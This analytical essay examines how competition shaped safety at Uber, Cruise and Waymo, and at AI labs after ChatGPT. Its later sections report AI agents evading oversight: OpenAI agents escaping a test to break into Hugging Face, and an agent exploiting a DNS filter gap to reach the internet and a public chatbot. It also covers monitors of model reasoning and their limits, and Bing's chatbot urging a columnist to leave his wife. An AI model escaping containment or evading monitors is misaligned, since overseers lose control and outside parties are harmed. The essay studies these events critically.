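In December 2016 Uber began carrying passengers in self-driving Volvos in San Francisco without the permit that California required. Uber argued that it did not need one because the cars could not drive continuously without a person watching. Yet it promoted them as "self-driving", and 20 other companies were testing with the permit (Galvan, 2016, *Uber moves self-driving cars from California to Arizona*). In a letter to Levandowski, the California Attorney General (2016) told Uber to take the cars off the road.

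California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) could have issued Uber a permit within 72 hours of a complete application, according to The Drive's *California DMV Revokes Registrations for Autonomous Uber Fleet*. But permit holders had to report crashes and, each year, how often the automatic system had disengaged or a person had taken over. Uber refused to apply, and the DMV revoked the registrations of its 16 cars.

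The next day Uber sent the cars to Arizona, whose governor, Doug Ducey, had been courting the company on social media. "California may not want you, but we do," he said. ADOT's *Statement on Uber relocating self-driving vehicle testing to Arizona* (2016) presented the absence of special permits as one reason the state was ideal for testing.

Arizona did have a Self-Driving Vehicle Oversight Committee, which Ducey created by executive order in August 2015. An official from his office chaired it, and ADOT described its job as creating "the most supportive environment possible while also promoting public safety". Its first meeting came a year after the order and lasted 42 minutes, according to ABC15's *Governor's Office*. It met once more, and the governor's office later said it had fulfilled its purpose. Phoenix New Times reports that an informal team replaced it and makes no decisions on applications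 to operate. Arizona had made the same people responsible for promoting and overseeing a technology.

In 2018 Governor Ducey's office released emails between his staff and Uber. VOA's *Emails Detail Arizona Governor's Relationship With Uber* describes how the staff set up meetings for the company, directed its executives to city officials who could lift a ban at Phoenix airport, and posted a message Uber had suggested. The Guardian reported that the emails also showed secret testing in 2016, which Ducey's spokesman denied. 12 News, a Phoenix television station, found that the Guardian's claim rested largely on one email from an Uber executive. The evidence of a close relationship is therefore much stronger than the evidence of secrecy.

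Arizona competed by regulating lightly, which also left state officials with no routine way to learn how Uber's tests were going. The state asked for no application, safety plan or reports. On 1 March 2018 Ducey signed another order, which let companies run cars with nobody inside if they declared in writing that they met a few conditions. ADOT had no process for checking the declarations, and cars with a person on board, like Uber's, did not need one.

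### The crash in Tempe

At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, one of Uber's Volvos struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, aged 49, as she pushed a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that investigates accidents but cannot regulate companies, reconstructed the last seconds from the car's data. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) gives this sequence:

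| Seconds before impact | How the software classified Herzberg | What it predicted or did |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | Alternately vehicle and unknown object | Either stationary or driving along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Riding along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Partly in the car's lane; planned to steer around her |
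| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path; held back braking for one second |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | Sounded an alert and began to slow gently |

The sensors worked, but whenever the software reclassified an object, it discarded the object's earlier positions, so it kept losing the evidence that Herzberg was walking across the road. The software also assigned likely goals to the objects it recognised, but Uber's engineers had not given pedestrians the goal of crossing away from a crosswalk. Yet Uber's training course prepared its human operators for jaywalkers, and operators said they met them routinely. The engineers had left something ordinary out of their model of the world, as the designers of the Thule radar did when they left out the moon.

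When the software did recognise an emergency, it delayed braking for a second. Uber had added this delay to keep false alarms from making the car brake violently. After the delay, the software would brake hard only if that could prevent a collision altogether. Otherwise the car merely slowed down, although a slower impact is less likely to kill. Herzberg was hit at 39 miles an hour. A rough calculation from the NTSB's figures suggests that full braking starting 1.2 seconds before impact, allowing a third of a second for the brakes to take effect, would have cut that to about 20.

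The Volvo also had its own emergency braking, which Uber had switched off during automatic driving because its radar and Uber's could interfere with each other. Later tests suggested that the Volvo's braking would have prevented the crash or reduced the speed of impact.

That left the operator, whose job was to watch the road and take over. She was streaming a television show on her phone and had looked down for about a third of the trip. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react and avoid the crash. It named the operator's distraction as the probable cause. The contributing factors it listed were Uber's poor safety practices, Arizona's weak oversight, and Herzberg's decision to cross there while impaired by methamphetamine. Prosecutors decided in 2019 not to charge Uber. The operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received probation.

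Her inattention was predictable, because people are bad at watching a machine that rarely fails and get worse as it improves, an effect called automation complacency. She had driven this route 73 times without a crash. Uber had put a camera in each car facing the operator, but supervisors seldom looked at the recordings. When they did, they caught operators using phones, 18 of them between April 2017 and February 2018, and Uber dismissed nine.

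During those same months, Uber cut the crew of each car from two people to one. Its self-driving division had more than 1,000 employees but no safety department and no formal safety plan. The head of operations, who had no background in safety management, also served as safety manager.

### How much the race explains

The removal of the second operator is the clearest sign of production pressure, because Uber told investigators that the change allowed it to put more test cars on the road. A new tablet had also made it easier for one person to do the second operator's main task, logging the car's mistakes. Bruce Landsberg, the NTSB's vice chairman, thought Uber's managers had also grown complacent because the tests were going well.

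Press reports from 2018 suggest that Uber's tests were going poorly. According to The New York Times, its cars in Arizona struggled to average 13 miles before a human had to step in, while managers prepared a demonstration ride for the new chief executive and aimed to start a driverless service by the end of the year. The Information reported that Robbie Miller, an operations manager, warned executives by email five days before the crash that the cars were hitting things far too often, and proposed cutting the fleet and restoring the second operator. If these accounts are right, senior managers were more confident in the cars than the people closest to the testing, as the certainty trough predicts.

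Other failures had less to do with haste. Uber could have watched a sample of the camera recordings without delaying the project by a day. A deadline also does not explain why engineers who knew about jaywalkers failed to include them in the software. Uber had the money for a safety department too, since it created one within months of the crash. It is less clear whether haste explains the radar conflict. Uber later solved it with Volvo by changing the frequency of its own radars, which it could have done earlier if it had been less hurried or more concerned about the risk.

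Competing companies staffed their cars differently. Fortune (2019) reported that Cruise kept two people in each car. Waymo did not always do so. In June 2018, according to press reports, a Waymo driver working alone fell asleep on a California freeway and the car hit the median, though nobody was seriously hurt. Waymo then put a second person in the car on night shifts.

Scrutiny returned quickly at Uber but slowly in Arizona. Uber stopped testing the day after the crash, and Ducey suspended the company's permission to test a week later. But a state spokesman said no new rules were coming (Gastelu, 2018, *After deadly Uber crash, Arizona DOT confirms no changes*). Toyota paused its own tests, while Ford, Nissan, General Motors and Waymo carried on, according to Automotive Fleet. The NTSB recommended that Arizona require an application with a safety plan. Instead, a 2021 state law made much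 of the March 2018 order permanent, according to ADOT's *Autonomous Vehicles Testing and Operating in the State of Arizona*.

The crash strongly influenced the guidance drawn up by Pennsylvania, where Uber also tested. Companies testing there above 25 miles an hour had to use two people or give a lone operator extra training. In December 2018 Uber resumed road testing in Pittsburgh with two people in each car, driving a one-mile loop at no more than 25 miles an hour. Its software now kept an object's history after reclassifying it, and the Volvo's emergency braking system stayed enabled. Two years later Uber handed its self-driving division to Aurora, another self-driving company, and paid $400 million for a stake in Aurora.

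### Cruise in San Francisco

The federal regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), had relied on voluntary safety reports. By the end of 2019 only 16 companies had filed one, although 62 held testing permits in California alone. In 2021 NHTSA ordered companies to report crashes involving automated cars.

Cruise was expanding fast, and Kyle Vogt, its co-founder and chief executive, forecast revenue of $1 billion in 2025. General Motors had told investors to expect $50 billion a year from Cruise by 2030. In August 2023 a California commission allowed Cruise and Waymo to charge for driverless rides at any hour throughout San Francisco. The fire department had objected, complaining that the cars blocked its crews. Within days a Cruise car collided with a fire engine, and the DMV had Cruise halve its fleet.

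On the night of 2 October 2023, a human driver hit a woman crossing a San Francisco street and threw her into the path of a Cruise car with no one inside. The Cruise car braked but struck her. Its software misclassified the collision as a side impact, and the car pulled over, as it was designed to do after a minor crash, dragging her about 20 feet. She survived with severe injuries.

A human driver might well have hit her too, so the first impact is weak evidence about Cruise's safety. The dragging was a design failure, and what Cruise told officials about it was worse. In meetings the next day, Cruise's staff showed or tried to show regulators the full video over a faulty internet connection, but did not mention the dragging. Cruise gave reporters a version that stopped before the dragging and left it out of a written report to NHTSA. Quinn Emanuel, the law firm Cruise hired to investigate,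 found that more than 100 employees had known about the dragging before the meetings. The firm did not find that staff had set out to deceive regulators, but it blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude.

On 24 October the DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits, saying the company had misrepresented the safety of its cars. Cruise then stopped driverless operations nationwide, Vogt resigned, and about a quarter of the staff lost their jobs. Cruise later paid federal penalties, including a $500,000 criminal fine for a false report. In December 2024 General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business, on which it had spent more than $10 billion. It cited growing competition and the time and money needed to expand.

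The race therefore contributed to Cruise's end in two ways. Rapid expansion had used up local goodwill before the collision, and the delay afterwards left Cruise further behind Waymo. No published evidence shows that commercial pressure led anyone to leave the dragging out of the report, and companies with no rivals also hide accidents.

### Waymo's slower start

Waymo also fell short of its own forecasts. In 2018 it said that one new fleet could give a million rides a day by 2020. But it opened a fully driverless service to the public only in October 2020, in the suburbs of Phoenix, eleven years after Google's project began. It then took several more years to start in San Francisco and Los Angeles.

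An early decision by Google was directly relevant to what went wrong in Tempe. Around 2013, the company let employees try a system that drove on freeways under their supervision. Cameras recorded them napping, putting on make-up and using their phones at up to 56 miles an hour, and Google abandoned plans for a car that relied on its passenger to take over. Waymo's chief executive described this publicly in October 2017, while Uber was moving to a single operator in each car.

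That month Waymo also published a long account of its safety methods, the first under NHTSA's voluntary scheme. Uber filed one in November 2018, eight months after the crash. Waymo has since published its crash data with estimates for human drivers in the same cities, so outsiders can check its claims. Carscoops' *Waymo Says Its Cars Are Involved In 95% Fewer Serious Crashes* (2026) reports the company's latest figure.

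Carscoops' *Waymo Crashes 68% Less Than Humans, Then You Reach Austin* (2026) describes a separate comparison by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body that insurers fund. The institute compared 50 million Waymo miles in four cities between 2021 and 2024 with 222 billion miles by human drivers there. Waymo's crash rate was 68% lower, and its rate of crashes with injuries was 81% lower. Its crash rate was 76% lower in Phoenix, 71% lower in Los Angeles and only 35% lower in San Francisco. In Austin it was 4% higher, but Waymo had driven too little there for this to mean much.

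Comparing Waymo with human drivers is difficult because Waymo reports even tiny bumps, while the police never hear of about half of all human crashes. The researchers had to judge which of Waymo's 736 reported crashes a human driver would have reported to the police. They chose 22%, including 64 that happened while the car was driving itself. Others might judge differently, but the count would have to triple to eliminate Waymo's advantage.

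Deaths are too rare to compare Waymo's death rate with that of human drivers yet. About 1.2 people die for every 100 million miles that Americans drive. By September 2025 Waymo's cars had driven 127 million miles with nobody at the wheel. Human drivers would have had one or two fatal crashes over that distance.

### Waymo in 2026

Waymo, once slow to expand, was deploying cars to 15 American cities by August 2026, according to The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026), and the cars kept meeting situations that their software could not handle. *Waymo triplicó los choques de sus robotaxis en Los Ángeles* (Enrico, 2026) reports that Waymo's crashes in Los Angeles tripled as the fleet grew, although the rate per mile fell and most were minor. *Driverless robotaxis to expand into more US cities* (Gunn, 2026) describes an accelerating race, with two major operators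 adding cities.

Federal investigators have opened several cases. In late 2025 they began examining reports that Waymo's cars had passed school buses stopped to let children on or off. Waymo recalled the software and said it had fixed the problem, but the Austin school district then reported more violations. In January 2026 a Waymo car hit a child near a school in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries, and NHTSA opened another investigation. Hawkins (2026) notes in *The 5 Most Concerning Incidents Involving Waymo Vehicles* that software fixes have not always solved the problem.

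Roadworks on freeways have caused the most trouble. In June 2026 Waymo recalled nearly 4,000 cars after several had driven past closed ramps into construction sites (Miller, 2026, *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones*). Five months later, after further encounters with construction zones on Highway 101, California ordered Waymo off its freeways (KTVU, 17 November 2026, *Waymo ordered to stop driving on California freeways due to 'imminent hazard'*).

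The good crash statistics are compatible with the order because the insurers' data end in 2024 and contain little evidence about freeways, where Waymo began offering rides to the public only in November 2025. An average over 50 million miles of mostly city driving can also hide a rare failure that would be deadly at 65 miles an hour. Eric Teoh, who led the insurers' study, said that the current system of data collection "isn't good enough to allow continuous monitoring of a large-scale expansion".

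### Why the safety records differed

Uber, Cruise and Waymo believed much the same forecasts and competed for the same market, but their safety practices differed, so racing alone can't explain how careful each company was. Three companies are too few to show how much each possible reason for the difference mattered.

Money is the most obvious difference between the three companies, but the deadlines attached to it may matter more than the amount. Alphabet, Google's parent company, could pay for Waymo out of its advertising profits and wait. Uber lost about $4.5 billion in 2017 and thought its survival depended on the technology. Cruise had more than $10 billion and still got into trouble. General Motors had given investors a revenue target, and Cruise had to grow quickly to meet it.

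Waymo's six-year head start over Uber is a stronger objection to the idea that Waymo was simply more careful. A company in the lead has room to be cautious, while those behind it are tempted to take risks to catch up. On this view, racing did harm safety, mainly at the companies that were behind. The evidence from Uber fits this view, but Cruise was also behind Waymo when it kept a second person in its test cars.

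Leaders at these companies made choices that competition did not force on them. Google's managers watched the recordings of their drivers and changed the product. Uber's managers had similar recordings but rarely watched them. Cruise's staff did not describe the dragging to regulators, though they could easily have done so.

The rules explain less of the difference between the companies than they seem to, because Waymo ran its first driverless service in Arizona under the same permissive regime as Uber. A careful company did not need Arizona's supervision, but the state had no way to tell which companies were careful, and it suspended Uber only after a pedestrian had died. California required permits, which officials could suspend. They suspended Cruise's three weeks after a collision in which the victim survived, and restricted Waymo in 2026 over encounters with roadworks.

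## AI laboratories after ChatGPT

Arizona let Uber test its cars without a permit, and in 2022 American companies could likewise release a chatbot without one. The only safety review came from the company that built it. At Google, specialists checked new AI products against principles the company had published in 2018, and managers had let only a limited group of testers use its own chatbot, LaMDA.

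On 30 November 2022 OpenAI, then known mainly to programmers, released the chatbot ChatGPT. The Atlantic later reported that OpenAI's managers rushed the release because they had heard that Anthropic, a rival founded by former OpenAI staff in 2021, was working on a chatbot. Anthropic had finished the first version of its chatbot, Claude, that summer but held it back, saying that it wanted to run more safety tests and avoid starting a race. By one estimate ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months.

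### Google and Microsoft in early 2023

According to CNBC, employees at a Google staff meeting in December 2022 asked whether the company had missed its chance. Sundar Pichai, the chief executive, and Jeff Dean, who led its AI research, answered that people relied on Google for facts, so it had more to lose from a chatbot's mistakes than a start-up did. About a week later, The New York Times reported that managers had declared a "code red" and moved teams onto AI products. In January the newspaper described a slide presentation that included plans for more than 20 new products, a "Green Lane" to speed up fairness and ethics reviews, and an intention to "recalibrate" how much risk Google would accept.

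Pichai later said he had not issued a code red himself, though others at the company might have used the phrase. The account of faster reviews comes from leaked slides, which are good evidence of what managers planned but not of how many reviews they shortened.

Microsoft, which had invested billions of dollars in OpenAI, planned to present a version of its Bing search engine with a chatbot built on OpenAI's technology. Google announced its own chatbot, Bard, on 6 February 2023, the day before Microsoft's event. An advertisement for Bard wrongly credited the James Webb Space Telescope with the first pictures of a planet outside the solar system, and Google's parent company lost about $100 billion in market value in a day. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, told The Verge that he wanted people to know Microsoft had made Google "dance".

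Google opened Bard to the public in the United States and Britain on 21 March. According to The New York Times, two of its reviewers had recommended blocking the release because they thought the chatbot made inaccurate and dangerous statements, and Jen Gennai, who led their group, removed that recommendation from their assessment and played down the risks. Gennai replied that she had corrected mistaken assumptions and added further risks, and that it was not the reviewers' job to decide whether a limited experiment should go ahead.

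Bloomberg interviewed 18 current and former Google employees and saw internal messages. One tester had called Bard "a pathological liar", and another had written that its scuba diving advice would probably lead to serious injury or death. Staff made these complaints during testing, and Google may have fixed some of the faults before the launch.

Microsoft's managers were under similar pressure. The New York Times quoted an internal email in which Sam Schillace, a senior executive, called it an "absolutely fatal error" to "worry about things that can be fixed later". The newsletter Platformer reported that in March 2023 Microsoft dismissed the last members of a team that helped designers apply the company's ethical rules to products, but kept the office that wrote the rules.

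Within days of its release, the Bing chatbot told Kevin Roose, a New York Times columnist, during a two-hour conversation that it loved him and that he should leave his wife. Microsoft said that long conversations could confuse the program, and limited users to five questions per session. The company argued that only public use could have revealed such behaviour.

An earlier test in India weakens that argument. Microsoft had tried a version of the chatbot there months before, and a user had complained on the company's own support forum that it was rude. Public use had revealed the fault, but nobody with the power to delay the launch had acted on it. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee, said in 2024 that Microsoft had run the Indian tests without approval from the two companies' joint safety board. Microsoft first disputed this and then confirmed it.

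Bard and Bing's chatbot embarrassed Google and Microsoft, but no one has linked either release to a serious injury. The commercial threat to Google also developed more slowly than its managers had feared. Google's search revenue rose from about $162 billion in 2022 to $175 billion in 2023, and Bing's share of searches hardly changed.

### Safeguards that depend on rivals

In 2023 the leading laboratories began writing policies for what they would do if a model became dangerous. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, compares these policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* and lists among their shared features a commitment to halt development if dangerous abilities appear before the safeguards are ready.

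The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* defines two capability thresholds. A model with "High" capability could make existing routes to severe harm easier, and one with "Critical" capability could open new ones. Severe harm means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI commits not to release a High model until it has "sufficiently minimized" the risks, and to have safeguards in place for a Critical model during development.

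When OpenAI announced the framework, it also wrote that if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, "we may adjust our requirements". To do so, it would have to confirm that the danger was real, say publicly that it was making the change, judge that the change did not meaningfully add to the overall risk, and remain more protective than the other developer.

The reasoning is about marginal risk. If anybody can already get help with a biological weapon from a rival's chatbot, safeguards on OpenAI's chatbot protect few people, while their drawbacks remain. The argument works best if the two models can do the same things. In practice, a second model without safeguards may succeed where the first fails, and it reaches more people.

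The condition that OpenAI stay more protective than the rival is also loose. Suppose safeguards could be scored from 0 to 10, OpenAI's rules required a 9, and a rival released a dangerous model with a 2. OpenAI could drop to 3 and still meet the condition. Only its own judgement of the overall risk would keep its safeguards above that level. A small group makes that judgement. A staff panel, the Safety Advisory Group, recommends safeguards, OpenAI's leaders may "approve or reject" the recommendation, and a board committee oversees them.

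In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised to stop competing with, and start helping, any safety-conscious project that came close to building human-level AI before it did. By 2025, it was planning for a reckless rival instead.

Google DeepMind reasoned much as OpenAI did. It wrote in its 2025 framework that its safeguards would protect society effectively only if other developers provided similar protection.

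Anthropic's 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy was the strictest of these commitments, since the company promised to pause training if it could not meet its own safety standards. Under a footnote in the 2024 version, much like OpenAI's clause, Anthropic could lower its safeguards if a rival passed a dangerous threshold without equivalent ones, but would then have to acknowledge the danger and press the American government to act. In February 2026, according to Time, the company dropped its promise not to train a model unless it could guarantee adequate safeguards beforehand. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, said that commitments by one company made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

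The new policy separated what Anthropic would do alone from what it thought the industry should do, and committed the company to publishing regular risk reports. Anthropic would still delay development if its leaders thought that it was ahead in the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. This commitment would not apply if the company was behind or believed it was.

Anthropic's safety promise followed van Lente's promise-requirement cycle. The company made a bold commitment, outsiders came to treat it as a standard, and the company revised it when the standard became burdensome. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports, however, that in August 2026 Anthropic's managers maintained that their commitment to scaling safely had not changed.

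Anthropic has argued since 2023 that a laboratory that cares about safety must stay at the frontier, among the makers of the most capable models. In its view, some dangers appear only in those models, so researchers need access to them. It also argues that governments and other companies listen to firms that build the strongest systems, and that if careful companies stop, careless ones will set the pace of development.

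Critics answer that every additional company at the frontier intensifies the race. The argument also gives a laboratory no point at which to stop, because falling behind would always reduce its influence. The two sides disagree about whether other companies would slow down if one did. The clearest test so far came in 2022, when Anthropic held back Claude and OpenAI, reportedly worried about Anthropic, released ChatGPT. That result supports Anthropic's view that restraint by one company achieves little, but it also supports the critics, since the mere existence of a rival, even a cautious one, was enough to hurry OpenAI.

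### Less time for testing

Reports of shortened safety tests have mostly been about OpenAI. In 2024 The Washington Post reported that the company had squeezed GPT-4o's safety tests into one week before its May launch, and had invited staff to the launch party before they knew the results. OpenAI said it had not cut corners but admitted that the launch had been stressful for its teams. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that some testers had days to examine new models, compared with months for GPT-4.

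Most of these accounts come from people the newspapers did not name, but METR wrote publicly that it had examined OpenAI's o3 model in a relatively short time before the model's release that month.

OpenAI's explanation is that much of the testing is now automated, which is reasonable but incomplete. A computer can put thousands of known questions to a model overnight, but finding a danger that nobody has thought of takes people and time.

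Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, complained that the company's new framework no longer required tests of fine-tuned models, which are models trained further for a particular purpose (Fortune, 2025). Such training can remove safeguards or bring out abilities that the original model did not show. Adler wrote that OpenAI was "quietly reducing its safety commitments", though he was glad overall that it had updated the framework. OpenAI also removed persuasion from the dangers the framework covers. Shyam Krishna of the research institute RAND Europe thought the company might now regard persuasion as a matter for society or regulators.

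### Human-level AI as a promise

The laboratories are competing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which does not yet exist in any agreed form. The term usually means a system that can do any intellectual task a person can. Two recent papers treat AGI, in effect, as a promissory expectation.

*The Compulsory Imaginary* (Barkett 2026) compares two essays from the autumn of 2024. In *The Intelligence Age*, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, predicted great prosperity. In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, imagined the defeat of most diseases and a doubling of the human lifespan. Barkett finds the same four rhetorical moves in both essays. Each man denies being a prophet but goes on to predict the future. Each presents AGI as the next stage of history, which makes other futures look out of date. Each admits dangers, but within an optimistic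 story. Each also implies that his kind of company is indispensable, without describing it as a business with something to sell.

Barkett concludes that such essays create authority as well as express it. Voters could remove the governments that once produced grand visions of technology, but they do not elect the heads of laboratories. Barkett accepts that the essays are partly ordinary corporate signals to investors and regulators, but thinks that writing as the steward of humanity's future also changes what a chief executive can claim to be.

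The evidence is thin for such a large claim. Two essays in a similar genre will share features, and the close reading cannot show whether anybody believed them. Barkett's point about risk is also hard to disprove, because Barkett treats a chief executive's mention of danger as a way of absorbing criticism, and silence would look worse.

Belsunces Gonçalves (2025), in *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence*, focuses on investment. Ordinary hype is short-lived because buyers soon see whether the product works. "Deep hype" makes promises so distant and vague that nobody can yet check them, which keeps investors interested for longer. Venture capitalists, who invest in young companies hoping for a few enormous successes, benefit from that uncertainty. OpenAI raised the largest private funding round of any technology start-up based on a technology that has no settled definition.

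Some of the promises could be checked, however, and many forecasts of AI's abilities turned out too low. In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, paid professional forecasters to predict scores on MATH, a set of hard competition problems for school students. They expected the best AI to solve about 13% by mid-2022 and 52% by mid-2025. A Google model solved 50% in June 2022, three years early. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, experienced forecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and AI specialists gave it 8.6%. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind both reached that standard in July 2025.

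Forecasts of how AI would be used have been less accurate. In 2016 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists, because within five years computers would read scans better than radiologists. Hospitals still employ and train radiologists.

So "hype", in the sense of expectations beyond the evidence, is a poor word for the predictions about capability. They fit the definition of a promissory expectation well, because a forecast can attract money and authority whether or not it comes true, though an accurate one probably attracts more. The danger is that success in predicting test scores makes people more willing to believe claims for which test scores are no evidence, such as that longer lives will follow or that the companies now leading are the right ones to decide how fast to go.

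Predictions of danger can come true too. Axios notes that most of OpenAI's framework dated from 2023, when many of its concerns were theoretical. On 7 August 2026 OpenAI decided that its unreleased model Astra might have Critical ability in cyberattacks. The company had a rule to apply because its staff had imagined that threshold three years earlier.

### Resignations and silence

In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned from Anthropic, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (making AI systems behave as people intend), personally estimated the risk of extinction within a decade at more than 10%, but judged that current models carry little risk. The two seem to disagree more about how someone who believes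 in the danger should respond than about the danger itself.

David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also left by early October, calling the company's culture "broken", according to Digital Market Reports, a trade news site. OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and slowed down when it needed to. Robinson's criticism carries weight because his job was to describe OpenAI's safety work to outsiders. But people who resign are not a random sample of staff, and two resignations don't show what the thousands who stayed think.

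A survey by Movchan Agency tried to reach AI workers who stay in their jobs. *AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings* (Mousicos, 2026) reports that 82% of those surveyed had kept quiet about a concern in an internal meeting because speaking up felt professionally risky, and 54% had done so more than once. Asked why, 42% said they feared being blacklisted in the industry, and 40% feared losing shares in their company. Nearly a quarter thought their employer overstated what its AI could do.

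The survey asked about concerns over "safety, capability, or accuracy", so the headline figure counts a worker who kept quiet about an exaggerated sales claim together with one who kept quiet about a dangerous model. "AI workers" also includes many people outside the laboratories. A single survey cannot show whether people speak up less than they did before ChatGPT. The answer about shares is the most informative because it suggests how expectations could affect scrutiny directly. When much of an engineer's pay depends on the company's value, and that value depends on expectations about AI, the engineer risks losing money by voicing doubts about those expectations.

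### OpenAI's two pauses

OpenAI meanwhile stopped its most advanced work twice because of an attack by its own system. No laboratory had done this so publicly before. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents, AI programs that carry out tasks by themselves, got out of a test and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The attack involved compromised accounts at four services, and the United States Senate began an investigation.

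OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) announced a two-week pause in reinforcement learning for the company's newest models intended for release. Reinforcement learning is a stage of training in which a model tries tasks and receives rewards for success, often with access to tools and networks. The largest planned reinforcement learning run remained on hold. Many other jobs were also waiting for engineers to move them into safer environments, starting with safety research.

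In the announcement, OpenAI admitted that it had been monitoring the runs it thought most dangerous, but not every run in which a model used tools. Afterwards it required monitoring for all reinforcement learning and all tool-using tests of models at least as capable as Sol, an earlier model. Detectors now inspect a model's internal activity at every step and pass suspicious cases to more powerful automated investigators. If staff cannot establish within 30 minutes that a top-priority alert is false, they must pause the run.

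OpenAI estimated that the monitoring uses computing power equal to roughly 20% of the computing power it monitors. That is a large amount in an industry short of chips, and it is easier to measure than most claims about safety. The investigators rely partly on the reasoning that a model writes out before it acts. Research at Anthropic and elsewhere has shown that this reasoning does not always reflect what drives the model (Fortune, 2026). Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, said the company knew this and had designed its training to reduce the chance that models would learn to lie in their written reasoning.

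The new arrangements failed within five weeks. On 20 September an agent training on a search task was supposed to see only a stored copy of the web. It found a gap in the filter on the Domain Name System, which translates website names into numerical addresses, and used the gap to reach a public chatbot and ask for help. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026), the monitoring system raised an alarm within 15 minutes and a member of staff acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown did not work, and the run continued for another two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand.

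OpenAI then paused all training, testing and tool use for its most capable models. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) quotes its explanation that "our safety case assumed that the model could not access the live internet". A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use, and engineers write them for aircraft and nuclear plants. Because OpenAI had written the assumption down, it could see which part of its argument had failed when the model reached the internet, and what else depended on it. The designers of the Thule radar had no similar warning because they had never listed the moon.

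Training resumed on 1 October after 11 days, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026). OpenAI said it would start again with additional safety training rather than continue the run in which the escape had happened. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (28 September), OpenAI argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning. However, it called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and doubted that they could yet be as rigorous as those for aviation.

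OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, sets out safeguards for research, internal use and release, with a review before a model moves to the next stage. Training now runs offline. OpenAI can also halt a research job's output within 35 seconds of an order, according to the Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026). In September this took hours.

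These were real losses, and OpenAI chose to accept them while its rivals carried on. But the response had clear limits. ChatGPT and the company's other products kept running, the rules came after the accident, as at Uber, and no outside body decided when it was safe to start again. Earlier documents had also focused on danger at other stages of a model's development and use. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to meet Californian and European law, applies to released models and, only for some risks, to models in use inside the company, but both escapes happened during testing or training.

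It is unclear how much competition contributed to the escapes. Nobody has shown that a deadline caused the gap in the filter, and careful engineers also leave such gaps. Anthropic had similar trouble, though no rush was reported there. *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026), from the Beijing business newspaper 北京商报, reports that Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 cybersecurity test runs and found three escapes, which it traced to wrongly configured networks at an outside partner. Two of the affected companies did not know until Anthropic told them. Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to safety and reliability work and paused training it considered non-essential.

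### Slowing down together

If companies fear losing their place by stopping alone, the natural remedy is for all of them to stop together. The best-known early attempt at this was an open letter published in March 2023 by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, which asked laboratories to pause training of the strongest models for six months. Thousands of people signed it, but no leading laboratory paused. Elon Musk, who had signed, announced his own AI company four months later.

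By 2026 people inside the companies were asking for a slowdown. In July senior employees of several laboratories signed a statement acknowledging an "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" and asking governments to support a global effort to slow the automation of AI research. On 12 September Amodei published an essay calling on the industry to slow down together while safety measures caught up. Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind replied the same day that they agreed. A lawsuit followed, alleging that Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google had made an illegal agreement (Huamani, 2026).

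On 18 September four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued the companies that make them in a federal court in California, on behalf of subscribers across the country. They argue that when rivals agree to improve their products more slowly than competition would require, customers get less for their money. They object to firms that "substitute collective restraint for individual accountability", but not to a single company slowing down on its own or to companies asking Congress for rules. Their lawyer, Nick Rowley, also argued that private deals among profit-seeking companies are a dangerous way to control AI.

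American antitrust law gives the subscribers some support. Agreements between competitors to limit what they produce are among the most clearly illegal, and good intentions rarely excuse them. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had forbidden its members to bid against one another on price. The society argued that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings, but the court held that the law does not let competitors decide that competition itself is bad for the public.

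The subscribers also have to prove that the companies made an agreement. Since a 2007 ruling, showing that companies acted alike has not been enough. Four executives publicly praising the same idea on the same day does not by itself prove that they promised one another anything. The companies have also kept releasing models, which would help their case. Axios remarked of OpenAI and Anthropic in August that "neither is stopping".

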